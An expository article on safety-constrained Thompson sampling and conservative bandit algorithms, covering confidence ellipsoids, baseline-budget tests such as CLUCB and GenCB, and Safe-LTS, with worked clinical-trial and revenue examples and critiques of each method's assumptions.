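# Safety-Constrained Thompson Sampling: Credible Sets, Known Baselines and What the Guarantees Assume

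## Thompson sampling and what a safety constraint adds

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is a method for making a long series of decisions when the payoffs are unknown and the only way to learn about an option is to try it. Before each decision, it draws one model of the world at random, with probabilities that match current beliefs, and then takes the action that would be best if that model were true. William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial, but academics largely ignored it for most of the next eighty years. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Google, Microsoft and Netflix among the companies that now use the method.

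Its simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each of $T$ rounds a learner picks one action and sees a noisy reward for that action only. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with always playing the best action. If action $a$ has mean reward $\mu_a$ and the best mean is $\mu^*$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

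$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

A learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ loses less and less per round on average.

With a safety constraint, each action has an unknown cost as well as an unknown reward, and the cost must stay under a threshold. Regret then compares the learner with the best permitted action, so passing up a higher reward from a forbidden action does not add to regret. The learner must also find out which actions are permitted, and trying a forbidden one may cause the harm the constraint is meant to prevent.

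### Two treatments, one draw each

Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients recovered on treatment A, and two of five on treatment B. These counts come from a three-action example by Russo and colleagues. A Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is a convenient way to describe belief about a success rate. Each recovery adds one to $\alpha$ and each failure adds one to $\beta$. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, the data give Beta(601, 401) for A, with mean 0.60, and Beta(3, 4) for B, with mean 0.43. Belief about A is tightly concentrated, while B's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.78.

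Thompson sampling draws one number from each distribution, gives the next patient the treatment with the higher number, and updates that treatment's distribution with the result. A's draw is nearly always close to 0.6. B's draw is higher about 18% of the time, so B gets about 18% of the next patients. This is also the current probability that B is the better treatment, because the method always chooses an action with a probability equal to the current probability that the action is best.

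A greedy learner, which always chooses the option with the higher estimated mean, would stay with A almost indefinitely and miss it if B's true rate were 0.75. Thompson sampling would discover this by continuing to try B, but it would also nearly stop trying B if the results were poor. If B's next ten patients all failed to recover, B's chance of selection would fall far below one in a thousand.

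The trial might also tolerate serious side effects in at most 30% of patients. If three of B's five patients had one, the same flat prior gives a Beta(4, 3) belief about B's side-effect rate, which puts a 93% probability on B exceeding the limit. Thompson sampling would still give B to 18% of the next patients, because the calculation doesn't use the side-effect record. Subtracting side effects from the reward wouldn't really fix this. A treatment with an 18% chance of having the best overall score would still go to 18% of patients, however bad its score might be in the other 82% of cases.

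Russo and colleagues suggest a cautious variant that allows only actions whose expected reward, under current beliefs, reaches some floor. With a floor of 0.4 on the recovery rate, B passes because its mean is 0.43, yet there is a 46% chance that its true rate is below the floor. The filter uses the mean of the belief and ignores its spread, which matters most for a safety test.

### The linear model

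Separate Beta distributions work for two treatments, but not for a continuous range of doses or for mixtures of several drugs, where a trial of one action ought to teach the learner something about its neighbours. The standard way to share information is a linear model. Each action is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, for instance the doses of $d$ drugs. In the version that Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, use, the learner plays $x_t$ and observes a reward and a cost,

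$$r_t = x_t^\top \theta_* + \xi_t, \qquad w_t = x_t^\top \mu_* + \zeta_t,$$

where $\theta_*$ and $\mu_*$ are fixed unknown vectors and $\xi_t$ and $\zeta_t$ are noise. An action is safe if $x^\top \mu_* \le C$, for a known threshold $C$.

The learner estimates both vectors by regularised least squares, which means choosing the vector that best fits the past observations, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on its size so that the answer stays stable when data are few:

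$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} r_s x_s, \qquad \hat\mu_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} w_s x_s.$$

The matrix $V_t$ is in effect a tally of which directions the learner has tried, and how often. It also fixes the shape of the region in which the true vector probably lies. For the cost vector this region is the ellipsoid

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \{ v : \|v - \hat\mu_t\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t(\delta) \}, \qquad \|z\|_{V} = \sqrt{z^\top V z},$$

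which is narrow in well-explored directions and wide in neglected ones. Its radius comes from a theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*:

$$\beta_t(\delta) = R\sqrt{d \log\frac{1 + (t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true vector lies inside the ellipsoid in every round at once. Proving this requires more than textbook confidence intervals, which assume that the learner's actions don't depend on its past data, as they do in a bandit problem. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name three earlier papers that made a mistake on this point. Their proof bounds the accumulated noise no matter how the learner picks its actions.

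The learner or its designer chooses $\delta$ and $\lambda$, and the length $L$ of the longest allowed action is known. The theorem takes $R$ and $S$ as given. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$, and the unknown vector must have length at most $S$. The algorithm does not estimate $R$ or $S$ from data, so someone has to supply them.

With $d = 2$, $R = S = L = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius after 100 rounds is about 4.9, of which 3.9 comes from the noise term and 1 from the norm bound. A designer who wrongly believed that $R$ was 0.5 would compute a radius of 2.95, and the 95% guarantee would no longer apply. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) uses essentially the same radius and still assumes a known bound on the length of the parameter vectors.

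### From the ellipsoid to a set of safe actions

The estimated safe set contains the actions that satisfy the constraint under every cost vector in the ellipsoid. For a given $x$, the worst vector in the ellipsoid adds $\beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ to the estimated cost, so the set has a simple form:

$$\mathcal{D}_t = \{ x : x^\top \hat\mu_t + \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le C \}.$$

This is pessimism, which means evaluating an uncertain quantity by its worst plausible value. Bandit algorithms tend to use optimism for rewards, evaluating an action by its best plausible value, which encourages exploration.

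Suppose the learner in the example above spent all 100 rounds on one unit-length action. The allowance for uncertainty on that action is then about 0.49. For a unit-length action at right angles to it, which the learner has never tried, the allowance is the full 4.9. If $C = 1$, the only certified actions in the untried direction are those shorter than about 0.2, so the learner has to start with small actions there and gradually increase their length.

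The algorithm can start only because the zero vector has zero cost. Moradipari and colleagues assume that the action set contains the origin and that $C$ is positive, so the learner knows before it has any data that doing nothing is safe. Dragazis and Pacchiano write that their method needs no prior knowledge of a safe action, but in their model a dose of zero produces zero cost by definition, so the model seems to build that knowledge in. This is reasonable for a drug trial, but doing nothing may not be safe for a vehicle at speed.

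### Credible sets and confidence sets

The ellipsoid is a confidence set, so the procedure that builds it captures the fixed true parameter with the stated probability, for any parameter value within the assumed bounds. A credible set instead contains the parameter with a stated *posterior* probability. That probability describes belief after seeing the data, and it is correct only if the prior and the noise model are correct.

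Treatment B shows how far credible sets and confidence sets can diverge. Under the flat prior, the probability that B's side-effect rate exceeds 30% was 93%. A doctor who expected such side effects in about one patient in twenty might instead start from Beta(1, 19). The same five patients would then give Beta(4, 21), and the probability of exceeding the limit would drop to 4%. Using a 95% credible set, the doctor would certify B as safe after three patients in five had suffered a serious side effect. The standard exact 95% upper confidence limit for three cases in five is 0.92, regardless of the prior, so the doctor could not certify B using a confidence set. However, the doctor could not certify a safe drug that way on so few patients either, and if the prior rested on thousands of earlier cases, ignoring it would waste useful evidence.

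Given its Bayesian name, one might expect safe Thompson sampling to rely on credible sets. In linear bandits it mostly doesn't, and often no prior is involved at all. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the true posterior would be a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta_t$ with covariance $\sigma^2 V_t^{-1}$ (for a prior variance of $\sigma^2/\lambda$). The usual algorithm instead draws

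$$\tilde\theta_t = \hat\theta_t + \beta_t V_t^{-1/2} \eta_t,$$

with $\eta_t$ typically a standard Gaussian vector. The centre and shape are those of the posterior, but the spread is much larger, about five times larger with the numbers used above. As Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, showed, $\eta_t$ needn't come from any posterior. It has to be large enough, often enough, that the sampled model is optimistic with some fixed probability, and it must not be so large that the sampled model becomes useless. They describe the result as a generic randomised algorithm, which is a fair description.

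Safety then comes from a separate calculation. Safe-LTS, the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, samples only the reward parameter and uses a confidence set for the cost vector to determine which actions are available. Few methods in this literature treat the constraint itself in a Bayesian way. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) knew of only one earlier Bayesian method for unknown constraints, and it was for bandits with a finite list of actions.

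Regret can also be frequentist or Bayesian, and Hamidi and Bayati (2020) compare the two in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*. Frequentist regret treats the parameter as fixed and averages only over the noise and the learner's randomness, while Bayesian regret also averages over parameters drawn from the prior. Bayesian regret can therefore be low even when the learner does very poorly for some parameter values, provided the prior makes those values improbable.

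Bayesian regret is popular partly because it is easier to bound. If the prior is correct, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution given the history so far. The gap between the best values achievable in the two models is therefore zero on average, and Goo and Hong (2026) use this to cancel the gap in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. They add that the two models need not be equal, which matters for safety because an action can satisfy the constraint in the sampled model and break it in the true one.

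### What the constraint limits

A safety constraint can apply to the running total of risk or to each round, and the two versions can permit very different conduct. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give an example with two actions. One has mean reward 1/2 and no risk; the other has reward 1 and risk 1, so it always does harm. Suppose the permitted risk is 0.1 per round and there are 1,000 rounds. Under a cumulative constraint, the best plan is to play the harmful action 100 times, for a total reward of 550. A per-round constraint rules out the harmful action, so the best total is 500. A cumulative limit suits a budget, where underspending in one round can offset overspending in another. In a clinical trial, it would mean harming 100 people for 50 extra successes, and the safety of the other 900 would not offset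 that harm.

Randomising does not solve the problem. A learner that picks the harmful action with probability 0.1 in every round has an expected risk of 0.1 per round. This satisfies a per-round constraint on its *policy*, but about 100 patients are still harmed.

Per-round constraints come with two levels of strictness. Writing $(z)_+$ for the larger of $z$ and zero, the total violation in the linear model is

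$$S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t^\top \mu_* - C)_+ ,$$

and very cautious rounds cannot offset bad ones. Hard enforcement requires that, with high probability, $S_T$ is zero, so that no round violates the constraint. Soft enforcement requires only that $S_T$ grow more slowly than $T$. The violations become negligible per round, but their total may keep rising, and most of them may well fall on the earliest patients.

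Gangrade and Saligrama point out that hard enforcement is possible only with a known safe action. For exploration, that action also needs a positive safety margin, meaning that its true cost lies strictly below the threshold. Some soft methods rely on a weaker assumption, Slater's condition, which requires that some action with a positive margin exists but not that the learner knows which one. Slater's condition therefore doesn't give the learner a safe action to start with.

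Even hard enforcement usually limits only the mean cost, so a dose whose average toxicity is just under the limit will exceed it in many individual patients. Dragazis and Pacchiano set a much stricter requirement than most of the literature on safe bandits. The cost that actually occurs in a round must stay below the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their sufficient condition adds $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$ times the noise bound (about 2.4 times at $\delta = 0.05$) to the mean cost before scaling by the dose.

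In a bandit problem, an action does not affect the options available in the next round. When actions do have such effects, the standard model is a Markov decision process, in which each action yields a reward and moves the system to a new state with some probability. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost to each step, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under a threshold. The basic CMDP constraint is cumulative because it limits expected cost over whole trajectories, so a policy can satisfy it while passing through some very costly states. Slater's condition becomes the assumption that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the threshold. In Thompson sampling, the learner now draws a complete model, including transition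 probabilities, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy for a stretch of time before drawing again.

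## Conservative bandits: keeping total reward near a known baseline

If an acceptable baseline already exists, a cumulative constraint can apply to the reward itself, with no separate cost. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem through Zonlex, a fictional company that earns steady revenue from its website. The manager wants a bandit algorithm to look for better content, but the company needs its cash and cannot fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point.

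Action 0 is the baseline, with mean reward $\mu_0$, and the other $K$ actions are new. A constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the tolerated loss. In every round $t$, the learner must satisfy

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t .$$

This is hard enforcement of a cumulative constraint, because the constraint must hold in all rounds at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. It applies to mean rewards, so an unlucky month doesn't violate it, though it would still hurt Zonlex's cash position. The baseline is the known-safe action.

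### Saving and spending

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the learner's budget. Playing the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and playing any action with a mean below $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it. The learner can't compute the budget exactly because the new actions' means are unknown, so Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, uses a lower bound on it.

In each round it first computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for every action. The candidate $J_t$ is the action with the highest upper bound, which is the usual optimistic choice. Before playing it, the algorithm calculates

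$$\xi_t = \sum_{s<t}\lambda_{a_s}(t) + \lambda_{J_t}(t) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t ,$$

where $\lambda_a(t)$ is the current lower bound on the mean of action $a$ (simply $\mu_0$ for the baseline). If $\xi_t$ is at least zero, the learner plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

If $\mu_0 = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the one new action has a lower bound of 0, each baseline round earns 0.5 against a requirement of 0.45, leaving a surplus of 0.05. A trial that might earn nothing requires a surplus of 0.45, so the learner plays nine baseline rounds and first tries the new action in round 10. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it would need 99 baseline rounds. The baseline mean cancels out of this calculation, so these counts depend only on $\alpha$ when the lower bound is 0.

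One trial hardly narrows the confidence interval, so the second trial comes in round 20 and the third in round 30. Suppose the new action's true mean is 0.6 and the noise has standard deviation 1. With Wu and colleagues' simplest interval and $\delta = 0.05$, the lower bound stays at zero for roughly the first 90 trials, or 900 rounds. Once it starts to rise, the higher value applies to all the earlier trials too, so new ones come faster. If the sample average stays near 0.6, the learner plays the baseline about 1,470 times in all, the last time around round 2,100. Those baseline rounds were unnecessary, because the new action was better from the start, but the learner couldn't yet prove that it was.

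The constraint's main weakness as a safety rule is that unused budget accumulates without limit. Suppose reward means recovery, the baseline treatment cures half the patients, and the learner has used it for 1,000 rounds when a new treatment becomes available. The budget is then 50. If the new treatment never works, Conservative UCB will still give it to the next 111 patients without violating the constraint. Each failure uses 0.45 of the budget, which runs out before the roughly 140 failures needed to bring the new treatment's upper bound below 0.5. The budget grows even faster when the learner has found a better action, since one with mean 0.6 adds 0.15 per round.

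Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, rule out such runs by applying the baseline constraint to each round separately. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, keep the constraint cumulative but limit the expected shortfall to the order of $\log t$. The constraint of Wu and colleagues permits a shortfall of $\alpha\mu_0 t$, which is 50 after 1,000 rounds and 500 after 10,000. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues plays a random mixture of learner and baseline, and gives the learner more weight when its estimated losses are lower. Its limit on the shortfall holds only in expectation, and the baseline must select every component of the available actions with positive probability, which a baseline that always does the same thing would usually fail to do.

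### What the constraint costs

The obvious approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the baseline until the savings cover the largest total loss an ordinary bandit algorithm could incur, then run that algorithm without restriction. If that loss is 300 and each baseline round saves 0.05, the baseline phase lasts 6,000 rounds. In general, BudgetFirst multiplies the usual worst-case regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

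Conservative UCB pays an additive price instead. Over $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it satisfies the constraint throughout and its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{TKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what an unconstrained algorithm would pay anyway. The second is the price of the constraint, and it depends on how quickly the baseline builds savings: each unit of possible loss on the new actions takes $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ baseline rounds to cover. That is 20 rounds in the example above, and 200 if $\alpha$ is 0.01. A finer version of the bound also scales with the gap between the baseline and the best action, so the price is small when the baseline is already nearly optimal.

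No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, for long enough runs, any algorithm that respects the constraint whatever the new means are must on some problem have an expected regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\sqrt{16e+8}}\right\}.$$

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants and the factor $L$. Its proof requires the constraint to hold only in the last round, so enforcing it in every round increases the worst-case regret by no more than those factors. In the simulations, however, an earlier algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS, which enforces the constraint only on the final total, did much better than Conservative UCB. It could explore at the beginning, but it broke the constraint in early rounds.

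The learner doesn't need to know $\mu_0$ in advance. It can estimate the baseline's mean as it does any other action's, and the regret bound keeps the same order. It does need to know which action is the baseline, that all means lie between 0 and 1, and a limit on how heavy the noise's tails can be. If an adversary picks the new actions' rewards, the regret that the constraint adds in the available bound rises to the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this increase is necessary.

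### CLUCB: many actions, changing contexts

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to the linear model, with unknown reward vector $\theta_*$, in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. The available actions and their feature vectors may change from round to round, for instance with the visitor to a website, and the baseline becomes a policy that proposes one action each round.

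Their algorithm, CLUCB, builds the ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues around its estimate of $\theta_*$ and picks as candidate the action with the highest reward under any vector in the ellipsoid. It then tests the candidate against the worst vector. Let $r_s$ be the baseline's expected reward in round $s$, $B$ the earlier rounds in which the learner played the baseline, and $O$ the earlier rounds in which it played an optimistic action. The candidate $x'_t$ passes if

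$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}_t}\ \theta^\top\Big(x'_t + \sum_{s\in O} x_s\Big) + \sum_{s\in B} r_s \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s .$$

The minimum uses the same vector $\theta$ for every round in the history. This is less pessimistic than taking a separate worst case for each past round, which would combine different vectors even though only one can be true. The total still includes all visitors, so gains on one kind of visitor can offset losses on another.

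CLUCB satisfies the constraint in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its regret is that of the ordinary linear algorithm, of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$, plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$, because the learner falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times. For the two-dimensional example of the previous section, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a baseline that earns 0.5, the proof's upper bound on that number is about 73 million. In simulations with 100 actions and four features, however, CLUCB's regret per round started to approach that of the unconstrained algorithm within 40,000 rounds, and sooner for larger $\alpha$. CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds.

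This first version assumes that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward. Kazerouni and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a company has plenty of data on its current strategy. They add that these data may reveal little about $\theta_*$ as a whole, since they cover only the directions in which the baseline acts. A second version handles an unknown baseline reward by comparing a lower bound on the learner's total reward with an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned. Its regret has the same dependence on $T$, and it takes a lower bound on the baseline's reward as input.

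### A better estimate of what the learner has earned

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of Conservative UCB that checks the constraint with the true means, which a real learner would not know. Its regret was almost the same as with no constraint at all, so nearly all of the extra regret in Conservative UCB came from checking the constraint with pessimistic lower bounds.

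In their remedy, the learner adds up the rewards it has already observed and subtracts an allowance for noise. Neither step requires an estimate of $\theta_*$. The learner needs the ellipsoid only for the candidate action, which accounts for a single round. This helps a lot in high dimensions because the allowance for noise in a sum doesn't depend on $d$. Suppose the learner has tried one unit-length action 100 times, with the bounds of the earlier example. For $d = 20$, CLUCB subtracts about 133 from the estimated total, and the new test subtracts about 60. For $d = 2$, CLUCB subtracts only 49, so the older test is better. Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the new test is always tighter.

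When the optimistic action fails, their algorithm also now plays the most optimistic action among those that pass, provided it looks at least as good as the baseline, instead of going straight to the baseline. (They call the algorithm CLUCB2, which is also the name Kazerouni and colleagues gave to their unknown-baseline version.) In a test with ten actions, the new estimate alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. They picked this test case as the least favourable of 70 random problems. With 100-dimensional features, most of the reduction came from the choice rule. The proven regret bound improves only in its constants.

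Garcelon and colleagues also consider the case where a manager may check the total reward only every so many rounds. Between checks, the learner can fall below the required total, as long as playing the baseline until the next check would make up the shortfall. If the checks are far enough apart, the extra regret in their bound disappears. If a check could come at any time, the constraint must hold in every round, as in the original problem.

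A constraint on actual rewards can remove the need for a confidence bound. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) require the total reward actually received, rather than its mean, to stay above the safety threshold. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the baseline gives a known constant reward. Their method, GenCB, allows the next trial only if the total would still be high enough with a reward of zero. The constraint therefore holds with certainty, even if the noise bound or prior is wrong.

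GenCB also responds more quickly to a successful trial. In the running example, it too waits nine rounds, but if the trial in round 10 succeeds and gives a reward of 1, the learner can run two more trials immediately, even if the first of them fails. Conservative UCB would wait until round 20, because a single success barely raises its lower bound.

### Why the same test works for Thompson sampling

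Conservative UCB, CLUCB and the algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues are optimistic index methods, which rank actions by upper confidence bound. But they choose a candidate and test it in separate steps, and the safety proof uses only the test.

CLUCB's safety proof relies on two facts. The ellipsoid's guarantee holds however the learner picks its actions, and a candidate action passes the test only if the constraint holds for every vector in the ellipsoid. A Thompson sampler can therefore draw a vector, propose the best action for that draw, and apply the same test to it. Only the regret analysis has to change. The total regret is at most the sampler's regret in the rounds where its proposal passes, plus the baseline's gap to the best action, summed over the rounds that fall back to the baseline.

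In the two-treatment example, Thompson sampling gave treatment B to 18% of patients. With A as the baseline, $\alpha = 0.1$, no credit for past patients and a lower bound of zero for B, the test would allow B for at most one patient in ten. This constraint covers only the reward, so the test would not account for B's side effects.

*Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) presents a version for linear rewards called LinCCB-TS, which runs linear Thompson sampling and tests each proposed action before playing it. With high probability, the constraint holds in all rounds. For feature vectors of length $m$, the leading regret term is larger than CLUCB's by a factor of up to $\sqrt{m}$, which Deb and colleagues attribute to the standard analysis of linear Thompson sampling rather than to the constraint. Their bound on the number of baseline rounds grows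 like $\log^2 T$, while CLUCB's is constant.

The LinCCB-TS test values actions at their *sampled* rewards, then subtracts an allowance for error in the draw and in the estimate. As printed, the condition seems to subtract this allowance only for past rounds, but it has to do so for the candidate action as well. Otherwise an action with an overly high draw could pass in round 1, before the learner has accumulated any reward beyond the required minimum. Such draws are a particular concern because the sampler proposes an action when its draw makes it look good. The plain CLUCB test avoids this problem because it never uses the draw.

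Du and colleagues prove that the more general GenCB turns any standard bandit algorithm with a bound on expected regret into a conservative one, with additional regret that doesn't grow with $T$. Their experiments use only optimistic algorithms, but the theorem isn't limited to these, so it also covers Thompson sampling. Some later methods for continuous control also fall back on a trusted policy when a proposal looks unsafe.

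### Uncertain baselines: certify the difference

When the learner has to estimate the baseline as well, comparing a lower bound on the candidate's mean with an upper bound on the baseline's can give a looser result than necessary. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates this with a candidate that is identical to the baseline. Suppose the learner knows only that their common mean $\mu$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The separate comparison uses 0.4 for the candidate and 0.6 for the baseline, even though both have the same mean. This gives $0.4 - 0.9\times 0.6 = -0.14$, so the candidate seems to use up budget. The true difference is $\mu - 0.9\mu = 0.1\mu$, which is at least 0.04.

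Cheng's algorithm, Reserve-C4B, bounds the difference directly. For a candidate $x$ and a baseline action $b$ it forms $z = x - (1-\alpha)b$ and takes the worst value of $z^\top\theta$ over the ellipsoid,

$$z^\top\hat\theta_t - \beta_t\|z\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

Errors that affect both actions alike largely cancel. For any history, this test admits every action that the separate test admits, and sometimes more.

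An optional second step corrects for early bounds that were too pessimistic. If the learner records each round's bound and never revises it, the poor estimates from the first rounds permanently reduce the budget. The refreshed version also recalculates the bound for the entire history with the current ellipsoid, and keeps the higher of the two totals. The newest total can be lower because a later ellipsoid need not lie inside an earlier one.

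Cheng simulated 200 rounds after 20 historical observations, with five features and 32 candidates per round. When the history covered varied actions, the algorithm played the baseline in 88.2% of rounds with separate bounds, 19.4% with the direct bound, and 0.5% with the refreshed version. When the history contained only the baseline, the figures were 94.1%, 91.8% and 12.1%, so most of the gain came from refreshing. Long experience with the baseline evidently doesn't help much with actions that differ from it, as Kazerouni and colleagues had warned. A separate-bound test that also revalues the whole history, modelled on the unknown-baseline version of CLUCB, still fell back to the baseline in over 80% of rounds with either history.

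No conservative variant broke the constraint in any setting. But the simulated rewards were exactly linear and the learner knew the true noise level, so these runs don't test how the variants behave when those assumptions are wrong. Cheng proves safety but gives no regret bound, so it is unclear how the method compares with CLUCB over long runs.

### Preferences instead of rewards

Differences matter even more when the learner never sees a reward. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that using CLUCB's test unchanged in this setting can make regret grow in proportion to $T$, even if the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

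In the counterexample, each item has two features, $(1, u)$, with $u$ random between 0 and 1, and its utility is $\tfrac12 + gu$ for a small number $g$. The probability that a user prefers one item to another depends only on the difference in their utilities, so the common term $\tfrac12$ cancels in every comparison and cannot be learned from any amount of data. The confidence set therefore always includes a vector under which the common term is zero.

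With $\alpha = 0.1$, the example sets $g = 0.225$. Under that pessimistic vector, no pair of items has an average utility above 0.225. The baseline's true utility is at least 0.5, so the test requires at least 0.45 per round. The learner can make up the difference only by playing the baseline, which it must do in at least 45% of rounds forever. Every available pair is actually safe, because the baseline in this example is always the worse of the two items.

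Deb and colleagues stress that the failure is specific to the unchanged test. A test centred on the known baseline utilities could work. Their solution scores an item by its probability of beating the best available item, which depends only on differences between utilities. The total score of the better items in the displayed pairs must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total.

Falling back to the baseline also has to work differently here, because comparing the baseline with itself yields a coin flip and no information. A learner that did this would stop learning just when it was most uncertain. MaxInP-BC, the algorithm for linear utilities, instead pairs the baseline with the most informative item among those that may still be the best. This satisfies the constraint, which counts only the better item in each pair. The constraint therefore sets no minimum quality for the other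 item, which the user also sees.

The regret of MaxInP-BC grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for conservatism that doesn't depend on $T$. In simulations with $\alpha = 0.05$, the unconstrained version fell to 84% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained version. Deb and colleagues got these results by shrinking MaxInP-BC's confidence radius to a twentieth of the theoretical value, so their theorem doesn't cover the safety they measured.

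## Safe-LTS: sampling the reward inside a certified safe set

A constraint on total reward lets a learner offset a run of bad trials with earlier good ones. A toxicity limit usually has to hold for each patient, and toxicity is a different quantity from benefit. Safe-LTS (safe linear Thompson sampling), which Moradipari and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2021, handles this case. It uses the linear model introduced earlier, with unknown reward and cost vectors $\theta_*$ and $\mu_*$, noisy measurements of both reward and cost, and a cost limit $C$ that applies in every round. In their medical example, $x$ is a choice of therapy, such as a drug dose, $\mu_*$ describes how patients respond, and doctors know the hazard threshold $C$ because it is the same for all patients.

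### Safe-LUCB and its exploration phase

Safe-LTS grew out of Safe-LUCB, an optimistic algorithm that *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) proposed for a slightly different problem. In that problem, the learner gets no cost measurements. The cost depends on the same unknown vector as the reward, through a known matrix $B$, so the constraint is $\theta_*^\top Bx \le C$ and the learner also gets some information about costs from every reward.

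Safe-LUCB starts with pure exploration, drawing actions at random from the small set $\|Bx\| \le C/S$, which is safe for any vector of length at most $S$. It then builds a confidence ellipsoid, restricts itself to actions that are safe for every vector in the ellipsoid, and chooses among those actions optimistically.

How long the first phase must last depends on the safety gap, the distance between $C$ and the cost of the best safe action. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, the phase needs only about $\log T$ rounds and total regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. But the constants can be large. In two dimensions, with $L = S = \lambda = 1$, $R = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, $C = 0.5$ and a matrix $B$ that preserves lengths, a gap of 0.1 requires about 16,000 exploration rounds in a run of a million. A gap of 0.01 requires a hundred times as many, which is more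 than the whole run. If the gap is zero or unknown, the guarantee weakens to order $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

Amani and colleagues assume a convex action set and a linear reward. Under these assumptions, if the best safe action has a cost strictly below $C$, removing the constraint would not produce a better action. The gap is therefore zero in every problem where the constraint lowers the best achievable reward, and the $\sqrt T$ guarantee does not cover those problems.

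*Linear Thompson Sampling Under Unknown Linear Constraints*, by Moradipari, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, replaces the optimistic choice with Thompson sampling. Its algorithm is also called Safe-LTS, but it keeps the exploration phase and the $T^{2/3}$ bound. The version of Safe-LTS with cost measurements needs no exploration phase, and its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ regardless of the gap.

### One round of the algorithm

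Before starting, the learner fixes a failure probability $\delta$ and sets $\delta' = \delta/(6T)$. In each round it then does the following:

1. It computes $V_t$, $\hat\theta_t$ and $\hat\mu_t$ by regularised least squares from all past rewards and cost measurements.
2. It draws a noise vector $\eta_t$ and forms a sampled reward vector $\tilde\theta_t = \hat\theta_t + \beta_t(\delta')V_t^{-1/2}\eta_t$.
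3. It builds the confidence ellipsoid $\mathcal{C}_t$ for the cost vector, centred on $\hat\mu_t$ with radius $\beta_t(\delta')$.
4. It keeps only the estimated safe set $\mathcal{D}_t$, the actions that satisfy the constraint for every vector in the ellipsoid.
5. It plays the action in $\mathcal{D}_t$ with the highest sampled reward $x^\top\tilde\theta_t$ and records the reward and the cost.

The random draw affects only which certified action is chosen, so an extreme draw can lead to a poor action but not an uncertified one. The safety guarantee therefore holds for any distribution of $\eta_t$, and the choice of distribution affects only regret.

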